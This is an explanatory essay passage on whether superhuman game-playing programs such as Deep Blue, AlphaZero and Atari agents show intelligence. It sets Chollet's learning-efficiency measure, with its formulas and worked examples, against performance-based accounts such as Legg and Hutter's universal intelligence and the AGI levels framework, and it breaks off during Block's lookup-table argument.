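# Does superhuman game play show intelligence? Skill versus efficiency of learning

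## What a superhuman score does and does not record

Computer programs have beaten the best human players at chess, Go and the team video game Dota 2, and have outscored a professional tester on dozens of Atari games. AI researchers have tested programs on games since the 1950s because games have clear rules, clear results and human experts to compare with. But they disagree on whether winning shows intelligence.

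The best-known results date from 1997 to 2020. In May 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½, after losing to him the year before. In 2015 the London company DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen image and matched or beat a professional games tester on many of them. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and in 2017 its successor AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions in April 2019. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human reference score on all 57 games of the standard Atari set.

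Those who judge intelligence by skill count these superhuman results as evidence of intelligence, however the program acquired that skill. In 1968, Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, similarly defined AI as the science of getting machines to do tasks that would require intelligence in a human.

On the efficiency reading, intelligence is the ability to learn new tasks from little experience, so a high score in a game the builders knew beforehand is weak evidence of it. Similarly, under a definition that goes back to John McCarthy, another founder of AI, machines should do tasks they have never seen and that nobody prepared them for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet contrasts the two definitions and expresses the efficiency reading as a formula.

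Skill is how well a system performs a given task at a given moment, while skill-acquisition efficiency is how much new skill it gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

### How programs reach superhuman play

Deep Blue chose its moves by search. From the current position, it generated a tree of its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on. At the end of each branch, a hand-designed formula called the evaluation function scored how good the position looked. The program then used a method called minimax, which works back up the tree assuming that the opponent always picks the reply worst for Deep Blue, and played the move with the best worst-case score.

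The difficulty in searching chess moves is the number of possible lines of play. The Computer History Museum's history of chess programs assumes 38 legal moves a turn, so looking eight turns ahead (four by each player) means examining about 4.3 trillion lines. Alpha-beta pruning abandons a move as soon as the search finds one strong reply to it, without checking the other replies. The museum estimates that this can cut the effective choice from 38 moves to about 6, which reduces the eight-turn search to about 1.7 million lines. Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second, so the full search would have taken it six hours and the pruned search less than a hundredth of a second.

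The Atari programs learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. DQN fed the last few screen images into a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers, which estimated the points to come for each joystick action. At first the estimates were random, and so was the play. After each step, the training procedure compared the estimate with the points received plus the network's estimate for the next screen, and adjusted the numbers to reduce the difference. Nobody programmed in what a ball or a paddle is. But DeepMind trained a new network for each game, so the one that learned Breakout (bouncing a ball off a paddle to break bricks) learned nothing about Pong.

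Deep Blue's method failed in Go because Go has far more possible moves per turn and nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function for it. AlphaGo and AlphaZero kept the search but replaced the hand-designed formula with a neural network that suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. The network's training relies on self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself. AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, while AlphaZero started with only the rules. In AlphaZero, search picks better moves than the network would alone. Training adjusts the network to imitate those moves and predict the eventual winner, and the improved network then guides a stronger search.

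### How the scores work

At chess and Go, people can simply count wins against human champions. Most Atari games have no human opponent, and their points are not comparable from one game to the next, so researchers rescale them. In the human-normalized score, random play is 0 and a reference human is 1 (or 100%). *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) gives the formula as

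$$\text{HNS} = \frac{A - R}{|H - R|}$$

where *A* is the agent's average score, *R* the score of random play and *H* the human's. ("Agent" is the usual word for a program that acts in an environment.) Anything above 1 counts as superhuman.

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the standard reference values for Breakout as 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for the human player. A hypothetical agent that averages 145.7 points would have a human-normalized score of (145.7 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 144 / 28.8 = 5, or 500%.

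The human in the formula is a professional tester, not a record holder, and the scale varies from game to game, so that score does not mean the agent is five times as good as a person at Breakout. In Pong, random play loses by 20.7 points on average and the reference human wins by 14.6. A game ends when one side reaches 21, so even a perfect agent that never concedes a point can score at most 41.7 / 35.3, or about 1.18.

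This makes averages over many games misleading. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point to two algorithms that scored above 50 on a single game, James Bond, which raised their means. The median has the opposite fault, because an agent can score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of results and averages the rest. For eight invented scores of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 3 and 50, the score of 50 raises the mean to about 7.1, while the median is 1.0 and the interquartile mean is 0.9.

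A score also depends partly on luck. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, whereas most published results were based on three to ten runs. Their runs made at least one published ranking doubtful, because the algorithm with the lower reported score may be the better one.

Some experiments change the game after training. A rule variant is a known game with one or more rules, layouts or elements changed, such as chess without castling. A zero-shot test evaluates a system on something new without further training on it. For example, researchers run a zero-shot test on a rule variant if they train an agent on ordinary Breakout and then test it with a narrower paddle, without letting it practice.

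### What the score leaves out

None of these formulas includes a term for practice. The standard Atari allowance is 200 million frames of play per game, which at the console's 60 frames a second is roughly 926 hours, or more than 38 days of continuous play. An agent that reached the same game score after an afternoon of play would get the same result from the formulas. According to Chollet, OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play. Judging how efficiently a system learns requires a measure of its experience, meaning the information about a task that it takes in while practising.

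The score also does not record how much computing power the player used. In *A Gamut of Games*, Schaeffer (2001) notes that Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, compared with about two for a human player, and admires the human champions for holding out as long as they did.

Another factor is a system's priors, meaning what it already knows that bears on a task before it meets the task. Deep Blue had many. Its engineers' slides for Hot Chips, a conference on computer chips, list among its design aims building in every evaluation term from the chess books, adding terms for every known weakness of computer players, and leaving room for extra hardware in case new weaknesses turned up. The Computer History Museum gives a slightly different account, in which the ideas behind Deep Blue's software were mostly twenty years old and the machine won mainly by being faster. The two accounts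 are compatible, and we can't tell from the match result how much credit belongs to the chess books and how much to the 480 custom chips.

Finally, a superhuman score does not record whether the system's builders knew the game in advance. Deep Blue's engineers did, and so did everyone who trained an agent on Breakout. Chollet therefore separates ordinary generalization, where a system handles situations that are new to it, from developer-aware generalization, where the situations are new to both the system and its builders. If an engineer studies a puzzle from an IQ test and writes a program that solves it, the puzzle may be new to the program, but the engineer has already worked out how to solve it.

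Chollet argues that experimenters can give a system skill by supplying unlimited priors or unlimited training data. His example is a deliberately stupid learner, a giant lookup table that stores situations with good moves and, in a new situation, plays the move stored for the nearest one. With enough data, he argues, it could master any video game.

This seems right in principle, but it needs care when applied to AlphaZero. Go has vastly more positions than any table could hold or sample densely, so a strong Go program has to handle positions unlike any it has stored. Chollet allows for some of this. He calls it local generalization, which means handling new cases of a familiar kind within a task that was fixed beforehand. He objects that a win does not show whether a system can do more than that.

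### Chess, and the complaint about moving goalposts

It was once reasonable to expect chess to reveal a lot about intelligence. According to the Computer History Museum, the founders of AI considered logic and problem-solving the core of human intelligence, and chess had long been a symbol of pure intellect in the West. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973), the psychologist and AI pioneer Allen Newell wrote that chess draws on reasoning and search, complex perception and memory, planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning.

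Chollet presents this list as the assumption behind the quest for a chess machine, that anyone who solved chess would have had to build those general abilities along the way. Newell's original claim was more modest. He worried that psychologists' small experiments would never add up, and he proposed that they pick one complex task, such as chess, and explain completely how people learn and perform it. He conceded that "no task is universal". His list describes what people use when they play chess, and he did not claim there that a machine would need the same abilities.

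In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought the programs that could would be "programs of general intelligence", which might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis recalled in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that he found this far-fetched even at the time. Hofstadter abandoned the idea when Deep Blue won the opening game of its 1996 match. *The Spokesman-Review* quoted him as saying, "My God, I used to think chess required thought," and he compared the machine's play to flying without flapping wings.

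Most of the lessons people drew from Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov were deflating. Chollet writes that researchers had learned how to build a chess machine but little, if anything, about human cognition, and that the machine and the know-how carried over only to similar board games. In *AI as Sport* (1997), John McCarthy extended an old comparison of chess with the fruit fly, the geneticists' model organism. He wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. Deep Blue's makers didn't claim it was intelligent, and said that if the building caught fire, Kasparov would run out and the machine would sit there. Kasparov was more hopeful about the game, and wrote in *Science* in 2018 that AlphaZero showed chess was still useful as a laboratory of cognition.

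To some people, all this looked like sore losing. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had told his students that such a win was many years off. A year later, in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he noted how many people were rushing to assure everyone that the machine wasn't really intelligent. This pattern is called the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, complained that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics answered that it wasn't thinking. Chollet also quotes Reed, who objected that a machine gets less credit than a person would for the same feat: "If I beat the world's chess champion, I'd be regarded as highly bright."

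Chollet replies that the same feat isn't the same evidence of intelligence in a machine as in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that could have served to learn many other things. We can therefore safely infer the general ability from the particular skill. We can't make that inference about Deep Blue, because it didn't acquire its skill by applying a general ability to learn. Its engineers had that ability, and the critics' mistake, if they made one, was to expect to find it in the machine.

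This is a fairly good defense of Hofstadter. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, refuted his theory about what chess requires. He could have kept the theory only by declaring Deep Blue generally intelligent, which not even IBM's team believed.

The reply is less decisive against programs that learn. It shows that skill alone doesn't prove a machine has general ability, but not that the machine has none, and AlphaZero did learn chess by practice. Chollet accepts that a learning machine may be intelligent. He also says in advance what would count as showing it, which critics who move the goalposts tend not to do. He holds that skill at a single task demonstrates intelligence only if the task itself requires learning new skills across a broad range of other tasks.

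## Chollet's 2019 proposal to measure intelligence by learning efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet first argues, without mathematics, that skill at a known task can't measure intelligence. He then defines a quantity that could, at least in principle. The definition needs a fair amount of mathematics because he wanted to put a system's prior knowledge, its practice and the novelty of the test on a single scale.

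### How engineers can buy skill

Chollet says engineers "buy" skill when they raise a system's score with built-in knowledge or extra training data without making it better at handling new situations. He uses the example of a lookup table, which plays the move stored for the nearest known situation, to argue that data alone can produce skill.

The table's ability to generalize from a stored example depends on its rule for what counts as "nearest", and that rule is the same whether the table holds a hundred situations or a billion. More data raises the score because the nearest stored situation is closer on average, but it doesn't change the table's ability to generalize.

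A lookup table might master a very simple game, but for most games the "unlimited data" in the argument is hypothetical. Suppose six numbers describe any moment of a game like Pong: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for each paddle. If we divide each number's range into 20 steps, there are roughly 20⁶, or 64 million, possible situations, fewer than the 200 million frames in the standard Atari allowance. With twelve numbers there are about 4 quadrillion, and a player seeing 60 new ones a second would need more than two million years to see them all.

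Chollet's argument still holds, because it requires only that a lookup table and a good learner could reach the same score. If they could, the score can't be used to tell them apart. The argument doesn't show that any actual champion program is in effect a lookup table. Chollet also claimed that the deep learning systems of 2019 were "conceptually similar" to one, but that is an empirical claim, and it needs evidence about how those systems perform when the game changes.

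In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet writes that a game-playing system's superhuman play lasts until someone makes a small rule change that a person could adapt to instantly. Engineers then have to retrain the system or rebuild it from scratch.

### Levels of generalization

If skill is the wrong thing to measure, the natural replacement is how much novelty a system can cope with. Chollet distinguishes four levels.

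- **None.** A program that plays tic-tac-toe by running through every possible game never meets anything uncertain, so in his terms it doesn't generalize.
- **Local.** The system handles new cases from a familiar source. An image classifier that has trained on many labelled photos of cats and dogs can sort new photos of cats and dogs. Chollet thinks machine learning had been concerned with this level from the 1950s up to the time he wrote.
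- **Broad.** The system handles a whole category of related tasks, including situations its makers could not have foreseen. His example is a robot that can enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee.
- **Extreme.** The system handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything it has met. In 2019 he put humans here, possibly along with other intelligent species, and no machines.

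In games, an agent needs local generalization to play a new level of a familiar game and broad generalization to play a new game in a familiar genre. Many researchers had tested agents on new levels and reported the results as generalization. Chollet objects that the developers could run the level generator as often as they liked, so they could raise an agent's skill at the test through more training, as they could for any other task.

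Playing many games doesn't automatically move a system up the scale either. The Atari set has 57 games, and developers know in advance which ones they are. In Chollet's view, adding more tasks to a test of skill still only tests skill if developers can prepare for each task.

### The learner and the player it produces

Chollet distinguishes the *intelligent system*, which learns, from the *skill program*, which plays, and attributes intelligence to the first. For a game-playing neural network, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the trained network is the skill program.

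During training, the intelligent system writes a skill program, which responds to a situation in the game. The system receives feedback on the response, updates itself, and writes a new program for the next situation. When training ends, it writes a final program, which responds to the test situations without further help from the system. The final program's skill is its average total score over all the ways the test could have gone.

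On this account, the skill program beats the champion, but intelligence is a property of whatever produced that program. That was mostly a team of engineers for Deep Blue and the self-play training procedure for AlphaZero. Chollet says programs that merely record an engineer's solution are no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a mathematical proof. Assessing the intelligence behind AlphaZero therefore means testing how well its training procedure learns other tasks and how much practice it needs for each, which no number of wins at Go can show.

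The division between training and testing is artificial for people, who keep learning during a test. Chollet accepts this and calls the frozen test phase a conceptual device. He says his framework would count a real exam as more training, but without feedback.

### Measuring information in programs

Adding up prior knowledge and practice requires a common unit. Chollet takes one from algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s.

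The *algorithmic complexity* of a string of symbols *s*, written *H*(*s*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity, because a short program can print "01" half a million times. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because with no pattern to exploit, the program has to contain the whole list. A game-playing program is also a string of bits, so it has an algorithmic complexity.

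*Relative* algorithmic complexity, written *H*(*s*₁ | *s*₂), is the length of the shortest program that produces *s*₁ when given *s*₂ as input. For example, writing a program that lists the legal moves in chess without castling takes some work from scratch, but very little if you already have a program for ordinary chess, because you only need to delete the castling rule. The relative complexity is therefore small, and we can use it to measure how close two programs are.

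These definitions don't provide a way to calculate the quantities they define. Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence* that no program can compute *H* in general, or even approximate it to within a fixed margin. Any number for a real system therefore has to be an estimate of some substitute for *H*.

### The formulas

Every quantity in the definition refers to *S*<sub>test</sub>, the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the test. *M*₀ is the learning system before any training.

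**Priors** are the share of *S*<sub>test</sub> that the system already contains at the start:

$$P = \frac{H(S_{\text{test}}) - H(S_{\text{test}} \mid M_0)}{H(S_{\text{test}})}$$

*P* ranges from 0, when the starting system is no help in writing the solution, to close to 1, when the solution follows from it almost immediately. Only relevant knowledge counts, so a system that contains an encyclopedia is hardly penalized for it when learning Breakout, apart from the small effort of finding what it needs.

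**Generalization difficulty** is how far the behaviour a test requires differs from the behaviour that sufficed in training. Let *S*<sub>train</sub> be the shortest program that would have done as well as possible in the training situations. Then

$$GD = \frac{H(S_{\text{test}} \mid S_{\text{train}}, M_0)}{H(S_{\text{test}})}$$

This is the share of the solution that someone would still have to write, given the starting system and the simplest program that performed perfectly in training. Chollet's prose describes it as the share that these two explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained, and the rest of the paper only makes sense with the formula. Including *M*₀ makes the measure developer-aware, and he also gives a version without it, which ignores what the builders put in.

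The simplest program that fits the training data can do badly in the test, even though scientists usually prefer simple explanations. Chollet gives an example with three labelled points on a line. The points −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true) are for training, and −0.1 (true) is for the test. One of the shortest rules that fits the training points is "true if greater than zero", and it gets the test point wrong. Nearest-neighbour lookup, the stupid learner in the games argument, stores both training points and copies the label of the nearest one. It gets the test point right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. This program is longer because it keeps details that were useless in training. He thinks preparing for an uncertain future generally requires keeping such details.

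If the simplest program that gets a top score in training also passes the test, the difficulty is zero. This is roughly the case when researchers train an agent on Breakout for weeks and test it on the same Breakout.

**Experience** is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. At each step *t*, one asks how much the latest data *d*<sub>t</sub> could shorten the remaining work, given the system *M*<sub>t</sub> as it stands at that moment, and then adds up the steps:

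$$E = \frac{1}{H(S_{\text{test}})} \sum_t \big[ H(S_{\text{test}} \mid M_t) - H(S_{\text{test}} \mid M_t, d_t) \big]$$

Noise and repetition of what the system has already learned add nothing to the sum. But the formula counts the information an ideal learner could have extracted from the data, whether or not the system extracted it, so information the system fails to absorb counts again the next time it appears. In Chollet's illustration, a fast learner gets all it needs from the first ten steps of a course, while a slow learner needs a hundred. The fast learner's experience covers only ten steps, even if it continues through the rest, while the slow learner's covers all hundred.

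The combined measure is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\, \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \,\right]$$

Here *T* ranges over a chosen set of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope. For each task, *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and *ω* is the value the evaluator places on solving it. *C* is a course of training, and *p*<sub>C</sub> is its probability. The sum includes only the courses in which the system reaches the required skill, so a system that reaches it half the time loses about half its score. In simplified form, the formula is skill times generalization difficulty, divided by priors plus experience, averaged over tasks.

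*ARC-AGI Series*, a web page from ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs Chollet's tests, summarizes the definition as "how quickly can you learn new skills?" This is a good summary if "quickly" refers to how much information the learner needs, not how much time.

### A worked example

Suppose three learners end up playing a new strategy game equally well, and set skill and task value to 1. The numbers are invented.

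| Learner | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow self-play learner | 0.6 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 0.6 / 9.55 ≈ 0.06 |
| Human-like learner | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 / 1.0 = 0.4 |
| System that almost knows the game | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 / 1.0 = 0.05 |

All three would tie in a ranking by skill. On Chollet's measure, the human-like learner scores more than six times as high as either of the others, one of which got its skill from practice and the other from built-in knowledge.

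An experience of 9.5 means the learner received 9.5 times as much information as the solution contains. Suppose the slow learner retains only a tenth of the information it could learn from each position. It starts with 0.05 of the solution and has to acquire the other 0.95, so it must receive 9.5 solutions' worth of information. A learner that retained everything could never go above 1, because no piece of information would count twice.

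The third system's problem is in the numerator. Having *S*<sub>train</sub> as well as the starting system can only make the solution easier to write, so the difficulty can't be greater than the share of the solution missing from the starting system alone, which is 1 − *P* (give or take a small constant). With priors of 0.95, the difficulty is at most 0.05, however strange the test looks to an outsider. Strong priors therefore lower the score both by adding to the denominator and by capping the difficulty.

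If the self-play learner retained everything it saw, its experience would fall to 0.95 and its score would rise to 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6, the highest of all. The human-like learner's lead therefore doesn't come from its resemblance to a human. An almost blank system that learned without waste would count as more intelligent than one that reached the same level with a head start.

### Computing cost, and what he doesn't claim

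None of these terms depends on how much computing the system does, so Deep Blue's enormous search does not lower its score under Chollet's formula. Chollet left computing out deliberately. He lists efficiency in computing, time, energy and risk as possible additions, but says that efficiency in using information was the most useful focus for AI research at the time.

Because Chollet's definition leaves out computing time, it has a strange consequence for board games. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every line to the end of the game needs only the rules and a little search code, though no computer could ever finish running it. Taken literally, the definition therefore implies that any system that starts with the rules already has most of the shortest program for perfect chess. AlphaZero would have priors near 1 and a score near 0, no matter how well it learned, and so would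 a person who had just read the rulebook. Chollet almost certainly did not intend this, and he would need to limit computing time throughout the definition to avoid it.

Chollet has since moved in that direction. In *Deep Learning with Python* he discusses OpenAI's o3, which did very well on his ARC puzzles in 2024 at a cost that could reach $20,000 or more per puzzle. He compares this to cracking a code with a supercomputer, and writes that the whole point of intelligence is to get results with the fewest resources.

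In *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) tried to turn the definition into something they could calculate. They had AI systems write small programs for computer chores, such as running a Google search and saving the results. They represented each program as a diagram of connected steps, and estimated generalization difficulty by how much the correct diagram differed from the closest one in the training set. They measured experience as the logarithm (base 2) of computing power multiplied by training time, so doubling the training time adds only 1. The result can be calculated, but it includes computing power, which Chollet had left out, and treats priors as a constant, although he had thought measuring them was essential.

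The ARC Prize Foundation simplified further when it built new games for its latest test. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation combines data, time, computing and risk into action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs in an unfamiliar game compared with humans. A program can reason for any length of time between moves, because reasoning doesn't count as an action. The foundation also has a rough check for whether two games differ enough. If one program can solve both and is at most half as long as two separate solutions put together, the games are probably too similar. This check applies the idea of relative complexity to actual programs instead of the shortest possible ones.

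Chollet expects several definitions of intelligence to be valid in different contexts, and judges his own formula by whether it gives researchers a useful target. The formula therefore can't prove that someone who calls AlphaZero intelligent is misusing the word, but it can show that a program may be highly skilled without learning efficiently. Anyone who cares about learning efficiency shouldn't infer it from skill.

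### Conditions for a fair comparison

Even without numbers for the formula, the definition restricts which comparisons between humans and machines make sense. Chollet sets three conditions.

The two sides need a **shared scope**, meaning that both can learn the same range of tasks. No range is neutral, because human abilities are specialized too. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point next. Chollet therefore takes the tasks that matter to humans as his scope and acknowledges that this is a choice.

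A comparison of intelligence also needs a fixed skill threshold that both sides can reach, so that one can compare how much practice each needed to get there. Matches against world champions instead compare the highest skill each side has reached, with no limit on practice, so for Chollet they don't compare intelligence. A better comparison would count the games AlphaZero and a talented beginner each need to reach the level of, say, a strong club player.

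Finally, they need **similar priors**. The formula doesn't strictly require this, because priors and experience are on the same scale and more of one can offset less of the other. But nobody knows how to measure everything a person or program brings to a task, so Chollet recommends matching the priors. He proposes that tests rely only on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which humans seem to have from birth or soon after. It covers objects that persist and move as wholes, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. A test-taker with much more built-in knowledge shouldn't take the test, and one with less is at a disadvantage.

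If all three conditions hold, the more intelligent system is the one that needs less experience on average. Hardly any famous match between a human and a program meets even two of them. The conditions also weaken some easy dismissals of machines. If an Atari agent needs 900 hours where a person needs two, part of the gap may come from what the person knew beforehand, and we can't tell how large that part is from the hours alone.

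### Turning existing games into tests of generalization

Chollet wanted researchers to keep using games, and near the end of the paper he suggests a way to turn any game that programs already play well into a test of intelligence.

Developers train their AI on some game X as usual. Meanwhile, an independent arbiter designs several alternative versions of X and keeps them secret from the developers. The alternatives must have related but novel gameplay, not just new levels, so that the simplest program that plays X perfectly would not play them perfectly. The trained AI then learns each alternative. Its score depends on how much experience it needs to reach a set level of skill, adjusted for how different the alternative is from X. Averaging over many starting games gives a measure of general intelligence.

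For Dota 2, Chollet suggests measuring how efficiently a trained AI learns other games of the same genre, such as League of Legends or Heroes of the Storm. A simpler but weaker test would measure how long OpenAI Five, which could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, takes to master new ones. He notes that a strong human player can play a new character at a high level on the first try.

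Each part of the design answers one of Chollet's objections to ordinary scores. Secrecy stops developers from building in the answer, novel gameplay keeps generalization difficulty above zero, and counting experience stops the AI from reaching the threshold through extra practice alone. Adjusting for difficulty is hard because it depends on quantities that nobody can compute. For his own puzzles, Chollet hoped to estimate difficulty from how well people do on them, and an arbiter could try the same with games. The design is also expensive to maintain, since a set of variants is no longer secret once developers have seen it.

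Researchers now commonly separate some of these kinds of change. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, distinguishes tests that change the map, the mode (such as the rules, objectives or opponents) and the game itself. It also warns that testing an agent as it is measures a different form of transfer from testing it after further training on the target game. Chollet's suggestion calls for a new mode or game, with further training allowed and counted.

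Most later tests use only part of this design. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, for instance, tested trained agents on altered Atari games zero-shot, with no chance to practise. An agent that fails such a test has learned something too narrow to work in the altered game. But the test doesn't show whether the agent would need ten minutes or another 900 hours to relearn the game, which is the difference that matters under Chollet's definition.

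## The case for judging by performance, and objections to the efficiency measure

The argument for judging intelligence by skill starts from the fact that people can check skill without first deciding what understanding is. Anyone can replay a game and see that a program found better moves than the world champion, and the moves are just as good if the program needed 45,000 years of practice to find them. Like Alan Turing, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, separate the question of whether a machine can think from the question of what it can do. They hold that the second is easier to measure and matters more for judging a machine's effects.

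However, the best proposals for judging intelligence by skill measure it over many tasks rather than in a single game. This makes them closer to Chollet's view than people usually suggest.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter worked out the most general version in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They went through definitions by psychologists and boiled them down to one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, so a board game, a maze and an exam all qualify. Their formula is

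$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. *E* contains every environment that a computer can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in μ. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Chollet writes the same kind of quantity as *H*.

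There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that prefer simple explanations, as Occam's razor recommends. IQ tests also reward this preference. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

Suppose only three environments exist. The complexities and rewards below are invented, and the real figure for chess would be far larger.

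| Environment | *K* in bits | Weight | Chess champion's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a biased coin | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Small maze | 6 | 0.0156 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 12 | 0.0002 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.0002** | **0.106** |

The simple learner, which can't play chess at all, scores more than 400 times as high as the champion. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that only records which actions have led to reward after which observations, because Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess. So a champion at only one game scores very low on this measure of performance.

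It also rewards fast learning, because total reward is capped. In one of their examples, the environment gives a reward of 2<sup>−k</sup> on move *k* if the agent has just switched between "up" and "down". Apart from any reward earned earlier by luck, an agent that learns this rule after three moves can still collect 1/8, while one that needs ten moves can collect less than 1/1000. Both play perfectly once they have learned the rule, so a test of their final skill would score them equally. Not every environment favors the faster learner, though. If an environment gives no reward until the millionth move, the slower agent loses nothing.

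Legg and Hutter wanted speed of learning to count toward intelligence, which they describe as "the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as possible" within the limits of the problem. They also remark, in line with Chollet's view, that Kasparov would still be formidable if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers intervened.

The two sides disagree about whether a measure of intelligence should account for what an agent knew or practiced before the test. Legg and Hutter's formula treats the agent as a rule for choosing the next action, so built-in knowledge and earlier practice don't lower its score. Chollet's measure counts both against the agent. He also rejects the idea of one absolute scale for all minds, and compares general intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can climb, swim and play basketball, but can't survive on Venus. Legg and Hutter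 themselves suspect that humans might not score very high on their scale, because much of the brain is specialized for human senses. Chollet likewise objects to the absolute scale in Universal Psychometrics, an approach associated with the AI evaluation researcher José Hernández-Orallo. Hernández-Orallo commented on a draft of Chollet's paper and has since published a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence.

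The weights can also be disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights strongly affect the scores. With equal weights in the table above, the simple learner's total would be 1.2 and the champion's 1.0.

### Breadth, depth and reward

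Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, do without a single number. They rate AI systems on two scales, performance and generality. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" matches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each rating applies either to a narrow set of tasks or to a wide range of them. AlphaZero and the chess program Stockfish are superhuman but narrow, while Deep Blue and AlphaGo are narrow virtuosos. In September 2023 the authors placed ChatGPT at the lowest general level, "emerging AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks.)

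They partly agree with Chollet, even though their first principle is to judge capabilities and not processes. They cite him when they call the ability to learn new skills "essential to generality", because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. Learning is therefore one of the capabilities a general system must have, but they don't specify how little experience it should need.

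Later work has mostly debated the generality scale. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that a system is rarely just "narrow" or "general", and proposed five levels based on the number and variety of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that a scale with levels makes it harder to change the criteria after the fact, but that the choice and revision of tests still depend on the laboratory that wrote the framework. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), lists human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

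Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a commentary in *Nature* in which Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue that current AI is already generally intelligent by reasonable standards, once people stop judging it by the human pattern. Their argument is about general systems, so it doesn't support calling a Go program intelligent.

David Silver, lead author on the AlphaGo papers, connects games to general intelligence more directly. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve to maximize reward. An agent that learned by trial and error in a rich enough environment could then pick up perception, language, social intelligence and generalization, because each helps it get more reward. If this is right, self-play in Go is a small case of a method that could produce general intelligence in a richer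 world.

This argument depends heavily on the word "could". Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and complained that its authors repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The hypothesis also sets no limit on how much experience the agent may use, so someone could accept it and still agree with Chollet that today's agents learn inefficiently. And it gives no reason to expect general abilities from Go, where an agent can collect all the available reward without language or social skill.

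### Does the source of a skill matter?

All these measures ignore how an agent produces its behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block used a hypothetical machine to argue that no account of intelligence that ignores this can be right.

Block's machine holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Two people can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, so a huge team of programmers could in principle list every conversation in which one side always answers sensibly. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine would answer anything sensibly, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought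 of every reply.

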